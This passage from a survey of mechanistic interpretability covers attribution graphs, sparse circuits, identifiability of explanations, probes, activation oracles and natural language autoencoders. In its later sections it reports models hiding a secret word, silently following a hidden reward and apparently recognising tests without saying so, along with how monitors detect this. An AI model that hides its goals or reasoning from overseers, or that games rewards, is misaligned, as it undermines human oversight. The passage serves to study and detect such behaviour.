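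With attention fixed, the influence of one entry on a later one is the earlier entry's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. These products add up to the later entry's total input. The graph shows each entry, prompt token and error term as a node, and each influence as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes with little effect on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then manually group entries with similar roles.

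The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers strengthen or weaken groups of entries in the original model and check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

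The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, entries for Dallas activated entries for Texas. Entries for the word "capital" activated others that made the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these two branches activated entries that made the answer "Austin" more likely.

Inhibiting the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the entries for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited the Texas entries in the Dallas prompt and activated California entries taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because suppressing important parts might disrupt an answer in many ways, but few explanations would predict a change to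 "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some required a stronger intervention.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They say even these successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason these graphs capture only part of a model's computation. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that readable nodes supplied about 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, and error terms supplied the rest. When they traced influence back from the output to its sources, 61 per cent came from the prompt and 39 per cent from error terms. The unexplained share grows with each step back. If a fifth of the input to every node is unexplained,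 only 64 per cent is explained after two steps. Error terms can dominate on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. When a multiple-choice question offered three dates for the end of the Second World War, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model recognised the right date, because that step determines where the model attends. The graphs also show only active entries by default. In Claude, entries for familiar names switch off entries for being unable to answer, but a graph omits this unless a researcher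 knows to add the inactive entries.

The intervention tests are fairly coarse too. The graph's estimate of how strongly one entry influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier entry, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the results were similar one layer later and diverged considerably over further layers. Some of this mismatch may come from simplifying the graphs. In one example, a chain of seven steps between entries for Copenhagen became a single step in the cross-layer version, which is easier to read but would be unfaithful if the original model uses the chain.

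These faults come from a particular replacement model, and better transcoders or a way to explain attention could reduce them. Other groups can work on this too, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for open-weights models.

### Circuits made of neurons

Building circuits from a model's own neurons avoids the errors of a transcoder. Researchers had largely rejected this approach because they expected the circuits to be too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this belief partly to an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE entries with the numbers that a layer of neurons adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes the outputs of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

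They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, a method that treats the nonlinear operations as fixed for a given input. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made of SAE entries were about the same size, so SAEs offered no advantage in sparsity on this task. The connections were much less sparse, and it took about 100,000 of them to recover more than 80 per cent of the preference.

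Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study on the conversational version of Llama. Their program selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Their interventions are better evidence than this match, because they chose the neurons by hand and already knew the groups from the earlier study. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's answer in the expected way. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. A different model with different units therefore seems to use a similar intermediate step, so the step is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

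Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping the neurons automatically and improving the descriptions.

### Networks built to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to have small circuits from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

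The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else in the model at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel for reading or writing information. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

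Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes when a very long list diluted the average or an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raised it. The full model made both mistakes. This is unusually good evidence for the circuit, because it let the researchers predict errors on kinds of input they had not used to find it.

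The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

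A later replication by Drori found that small circuits can misrepresent the model's computation, even in these networks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test. They also worry, though they have not shown, that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

### Taking the weights apart

Attribution graphs explain activations, but the weights are what stay the same from one input to the next. Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights of an ordinary trained network into meaningful pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

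W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activation points along v_c and writes that amount of u_c to its output. Many such sums give the same matrix, so the training procedure looks for one that uses as few pieces as possible for each input. The other pieces must be removable in any combination without changing the output. Removing them all at once would be too weak a test, because the effects of removing two important pieces might cancel, as the changes in c and b do in the last row of the patching table. So during training, a program searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

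Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had clear roles. Some described computations spread across several attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer), which attribution graphs don't explain. A few pieces seemed to do two unrelated things, depending on whether their input was positive or negative, much like the two poles of a neuron.

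With all its pieces, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the pieces the method judged important for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The removals found by a short search for damaging ones changed the outputs moderately, but those found by a search eight times as long changed them drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches would be undesirable, but the result shows that the supposedly unimportant pieces still matter in some combinations.

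The method may work on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times as large. They narrowed down the many possible decompositions by tying each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes. They then used the pieces to recover mechanisms behind the task with Mary and John.

### From one prompt to all inputs

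The Dallas graph explains only one answer, because a different prompt produces different activations, attention patterns and error terms, and therefore a different graph. Explaining what the model does on every input requires a description that doesn't depend on the prompt, just as a program's code doesn't depend on its data. The weights between readable parts are the natural candidates. If one entry writes a direction to the residual stream and a later entry reads another direction, the strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, is the inner product of the two directions.

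Superposition makes virtual weights misleading. The directions v1 and v2, for example, are two of the three that share a plane. If an early entry writes v2 and a later one reads v1, the virtual weight between them is −1/2, even if the two features are unrelated. Such a connection, which either doesn't help the model or makes its predictions worse, is called an interference weight. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding these weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

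The problem is manageable when the range of inputs is narrow. Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. They considered only entries that were active on at least ten of these inputs, and most of the connections between those entries made sense. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9, and together they give 95. The same kinds of entries handle other sums, so this account covers a whole class of inputs, but it is still approximate. Suppressing the entries for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the entries for the final 9 should have given 92, as if the last digits were 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

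Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) attempted a description without such a restriction in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its neurons with a transcoder, and calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, transcoder entries and outputs.

In one example, the model is given "ACETYLCHOLIN" and correctly predicts the final "E". The last input token is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it, but someone reading the weights in order of size would come to it first.

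Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1.

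However, 15 per cent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. Interference doesn't fully explain the large number, because nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent account for 90 per cent of the total benefit. That would be about 8 million weights, though removing so many at once might have effects that the estimate misses.

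A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does by reading it, but a researcher cannot tell from the size of a virtual weight whether it matters. This is a serious obstacle to reading a network like a program. Finding out whether a weight matters requires data about which features occur together and how the weight affects the predictions. The description therefore depends on the data, and a connection that is harmless on ordinary text might matter on an input unlike any in the sample.

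The result covers only one way of dividing up one small model, so it does not establish a theoretical limit. Turner and colleagues doubt that ranking the same weights better would help much, but suspect the model would look simpler if divided into other units. For example, a single rule that tokens ending a word come before tokens beginning one could replace a separate weight for every pair of such tokens.

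## Whether a network has only one correct explanation

If researchers can divide the same network into units in several ways, the network may also have several explanations, and researchers need a way to choose between them. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence.

Identifiability can fail even for a single decision of the lender's network. One explanation for approving the applicant (1, 1, 1) is that they have an income and a house, since anyone with both is approved. Another is that they have an income and a guarantor, which is also enough. Neither explanation can be shortened, because no single input guarantees the loan. The network uses x2 and x3 only through their sum, so nothing in it makes one explanation more correct than the other.

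This case is harmless because both explanations are true, and the rule "x1 and (x2 or x3)" includes them both. It is more troubling if two explanations describe different computations inside the same network and both pass the usual tests.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The paper lists 56 formulas that a network of this depth might use.

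One common strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. To test a circuit, the researchers deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the output was still always correct. They found 85 that passed. They then assigned a logical step to each neuron in a circuit, and accepted the assignment if it was consistent with the neuron's activations and with the steps assigned to earlier neurons. Each circuit had about 536 acceptable interpretations on average.

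Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. They copy an intermediate value from one run of the algorithm into another, make the corresponding change in the network, and measure how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This is called interchange-intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both scored 100 per cent. There were 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate values to the network's activations.

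The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. Some of the circuits may also be alternative routes that the network really contains, just as either the house or the guarantor is enough for the loan. But neither point explains why two algorithms with different intermediate steps both got perfect scores. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone, though those layers had only three neurons each. Nobody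 can list every circuit in a large language model, so it is unknown how far these results apply to such models.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interchange tests come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. A mapping translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate group of neurons.

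In the lender's network, the neurons c and b can represent the variable "x2 or x3", whose value is c − b. For all 64 pairs of applicants, copying both neurons from one applicant's run to the other's has the same effect as copying that variable in the rule "x1 and (x2 or x3)". No mapping works for the rewritten rule "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)", because its variable "x1 and x2" is 1 for the applicant (1, 1, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 1), while x1, c and b have the same values for both.

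In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers then train a mapping that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and they intervene on those coordinates. Most studies allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

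- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The lender's network breaks the assumption that different inputs produce different activations. Suppose an engineer adds a neuron that copies x2 and affects nothing else. Every applicant then produces a different state, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table. For each combination of original and copied values, the mapping selects a network state that gives the output the rewritten rule requires. The rule now passes every interchange test, although the network calculates its output exactly as before.

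Sutter and colleagues used neural networks as flexible mappings. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. The mappings reached almost perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. On a different, yes-or-no task, the mappings exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a small untrained network.

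Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. That suggests these mappings detect something the model learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Researchers who use only linear mappings may miss variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way, but those who allow any mapping can find variables the network doesn't use.

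### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

An SAE doesn't require researchers to propose an algorithm, but its dictionary depends partly on the random seed used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only this seed and kept the data in the same order. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

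By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 entries, shared 42 per cent of their entries. SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, shared 30 per cent. Many of the unshared entries had accurate labels, so a single SAE can miss features that people would understand. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

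Later work suggests that much of the variation follows a pattern. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the entries reappeared in nearly every run, while about 10 per cent reappeared in almost none. Removing unstable entries damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries differed from run to run but always occupied roughly the same region of activation space, much as two people can describe one flat map with different pairs of axes.

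Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of entries were still unstable. The share of stable entries was far smaller on a GPT-2 with random weights. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguishes trained from random networks, which the usual scores for labels often fail to do.

Several methods increase agreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues start a new SAE from entries that recurred in many earlier runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each entry's encoder weights more closely to its decoder direction. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best combination of entries for each activation. Across four small vision and language models, the matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and the correlation between their strengths was 0.78. These figures were 2 and 13 per cent better, respectively,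 than those of the best existing method on each measure, but the search requires more computation during training.

Agreement between runs is useful evidence that a dictionary is right, but it isn't proof, because a method could make the same mistake every time. Choi and colleagues tested methods on artificial data with known directions and found that those whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better.

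### When a dictionary must be unique

Even a fixed dictionary may leave more than one way to describe an activation. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so 2v1 + v2 = v1 − v3. If an SAE allows negative strengths, it can describe this activation exactly with either pair of entries. Given two SAEs with identical dictionaries, one might report features 1 and 2 and the other features 1 and 3. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries always leave this kind of choice, so a stable dictionary isn't enough to guarantee a single explanation.

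They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must find nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries, if they meet these conditions:

- They reconstruct the activations almost perfectly.
- The entries used for any two observed activations, taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- The entries occur in enough different combinations and at enough different strengths.

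The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions and their number is unknown, provided few are present at a time. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) proposes that when the network carries a feature from one layer to the next, the dictionary must still be able to express the result.

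The most elaborate SAE that Nelson and colleagues tested was more consistent between runs on artificial data than on real activations. On artificial data, 99.7 per cent of the entries that were active in either of two runs were active in both, compared with 11 per cent for an ordinary TopK SAE. On Pythia 160M, the figure was 38 per cent for the elaborate SAE, 40 per cent for TopK and 63 per cent for a TopK SAE that allowed negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues think the elaborate SAE is hard to train. The theorem's conditions may also fail for real models, since SAEs leave reconstruction errors and some features form curves.

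### Does non-uniqueness set a limit?

These results might seem to show that nobody can ever know the correct explanation of a network. The argument would be:

1. A network computes its outputs in one particular way, so only one explanation of how it does so is correct.
2. Researchers can judge explanations only by testing what they predict about outputs and interventions.
3. Several incompatible explanations pass all such tests.
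4. Therefore, researchers cannot know which explanation is correct.

The weakest premise is that incompatible explanations pass all such tests, because the evidence covers only particular tests. Researchers can change any value in a network, so they can always devise another test. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, carrying it out will count against at least one of them. If they agree about every possible intervention, it is hard to say what fact about the network they disagree on. But nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers also need other ways to narrow down the explanations.

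One option is to allow only linear mappings, which would exclude lookup tables. This might rule out few correct explanations of pretrained language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of one representing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear mappings can also mislead. Suppose one direction in a layer records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the two directions, so that copying a value from a sentence about a woman makes "are" more likely. Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model normally keeps the two separate.

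They found such a mapping in Pythia 1B, and a more misleading one in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama mapping passed the usual test and appeared to locate a variable for carrying the one in addition. Copying "no carry" into 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. But in a simple extra test, the researchers removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, and the model still added correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to add.

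Explanations should also predict what happens on new inputs. In the 2025 experiments on untrained models, the flexible mappings worked on new sentences. But in a separate test, a mapping trained on one set of names failed on sentences with other names, so it had not found a general variable for the order of names. New inputs are therefore most informative when they differ in kind from the old ones. Testing on new inputs can't settle the case of XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

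Preferring shorter explanations also helps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. A lookup table does badly by this standard if its length counts as part of the explanation. But the two explanations of the loan to (1, 1, 1) are equally short, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks either. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one merely because it has one more node.

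Others reject the premise that only one explanation is correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so a circuit must have several interpretations. For example, the first layer of the lender's network can be accurately described as counting the house and the guarantor, or as showing whether at least one is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that sciences such as biology rarely have a single correct level of analysis. It recommends judging ways of dividing a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

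Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is true if the mechanisms imply different results for some input or intervention, but not if they describe the same computation in different terms. The two formulations of mechanics always give the same predictions, but two SAE dictionaries can lead an inspector to different conclusions. For example, the lack of an entry for deception in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks such a feature, because an SAE trained with another random seed might have produced that entry.

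Researchers can therefore still explain a network that has no unique explanation, but relying on a single explanation is risky. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind such claims, for example that a circuit includes every pathway that affects the output. An inspector can also repeat the analysis with other seeds and methods. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that checking whether different methods converge on equivalent features is easier than checking whether any of them has found the true ones.

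## Explanations of internal states in words

Labels for neurons and SAE entries describe one unit across many texts. Other methods describe a model's whole activation at one point in one text, for example just after it has read the first line of a poem. Depending on the method, the result is a yes-or-no answer, a list of words or several paragraphs. A fluent description can still be wrong, so researchers need a check that doesn't depend on how plausible it sounds.

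### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one question that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a film review is positive. They collect activations from reviews whose sentiment they know and train a classifier of the form

p = σ(w · a + k)

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights, k is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and k until p is close to 1 for positive reviews and close to 0 for negative ones.

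Probes can be very accurate, as Smith and colleagues found with harmful requests. OpenAI uses them in the first layer of its monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. The two first-layer neurons of the lender's network, c and b, illustrate the difference:

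| Applicant has | c | b | c − b | c − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither house nor guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe that calculates c − 2b correctly detects every time whether an applicant has exactly one of the two. The network never uses this fact, because only c − b reaches the output neuron. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a model to find out whether it relies on a property.

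### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input alongside text. These models, called activation oracles, accept any question in ordinary language, whereas a probe needs new labelled data for each new question.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program changes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder to

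h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the activation from the model under study. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added part as long as h. The remaining layers then process the result as they would any other token.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions that the studied model had received, such as the tone it should adopt. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it had to produce up to 20 of the tokens just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, because they need no labels.

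An oracle might do well on such questions by repeating the text, so the researchers tested it on information that the text didn't contain. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't mention the word, and it named the word correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, on secret instructions to a version of Llama, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52 per cent. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle. The results show that oracles can read something from activations that isn't in the prompt, but a single answer about a secret word would give the wrong word or no word about four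 times out of five.

When the information does appear in the text, a correct answer is harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. It might recover the words "a dull, endless film" and infer from them that the review is negative, even if the studied model had not yet represented it as negative.

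The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question could raise or lower the scores by 10 per cent. One oracle confidently attributed a model's answer to the memorability of an unrelated brand name. Training these oracles on a single narrow dataset probably made both faults worse.

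### From activations to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without needing a question. This is useful when an inspector does not know what to ask. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from this description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close. An NLA resembles an SAE, but it represents the activation as text instead of a few active dictionary entries.

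The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²

where a is the activation, â is the reconstruction, ā is the average activation, and E means the average over many texts. Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. A plain copy of the model can't make sense of an activation inserted into its prompt, so the researchers first train both halves on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the preceding text. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

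One experiment used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 normally follows with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's activation. If the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

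This experiment might only show that adding anything about mice makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another test avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and then changed the activation to match, odd numbers became much more common. A random change of the same kind had less effect. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the description seems to have captured something the model used in choosing one. However, the case is artificial, and it is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers.

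NLA descriptions have also helped researchers find a flaw in training data, which they could confirm without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote in it, as if the user were a native speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated only the prompts into English.

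### Good reconstructions and false descriptions

An NLA's training goal doesn't require its words to have their ordinary meaning. Suppose a model has only two states, one for legal texts and one for poems. The verbalizer could write "cats" for every legal text and "dogs" for every poem, and the reconstructor could learn to reverse the code. The score would be 1 even though every description would be false. Similarly, in early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some NLAs wrote increasingly garbled text while their scores rose.

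Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't depend much on exact wording or order. These changes wouldn't expose the code of cats and dogs, because the new descriptions would still mention the same animals. The experiment with rewards gives better evidence against such a code, as do tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results on those tests generally improved during training, though sometimes only a little, as when accuracy on one rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

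A description can also score high while omitting something important. If the topic of a text accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and a sign that the text is a safety test accounts for 1 per cent, a description that gets the topic exactly right but doesn't mention the test still scores 0.99.

False details may even improve the score. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Naming the wrong chronicle probably still helps the reconstructor get close to the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims from descriptions, deleting true ones lowered the score most on average, but deleting false claims on a related subject lowered it more than deleting irrelevant ones. This may partly explain why false claims stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about general themes are more reliable than names and quotations,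 and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

Readers can check a claim about a text against the text itself, but they can't directly check a claim about what a model represents about its own situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such claims change when they should. They took descriptions at 50 tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description suggested that the model was being tested. This happened in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be taking a test. Making the questions more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate in the expected direction. The measure is useful for comparisons, but a rate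 of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model treats a fifth of its conversations as tests.

### The Jacobian lens

Oracles and verbalizers are language models themselves, and their explanations can be made up. Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It instead uses a fixed calculation to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

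An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step, which scores every token, directly to an activation from the middle of the model. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, because the layers in between change how the model represents information. The J-lens corrects for these changes with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in the earlier stream affects the final one. E averages this derivative over pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. The lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step.

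Averaging across prompts separates what an activation is about from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose a small change in some direction raises the score for "Austin" by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, but raises the score for "Texas" by 1 on both. The average change is 0 for "Austin" and 1 for "Texas", so the lens connects the direction with "Texas".

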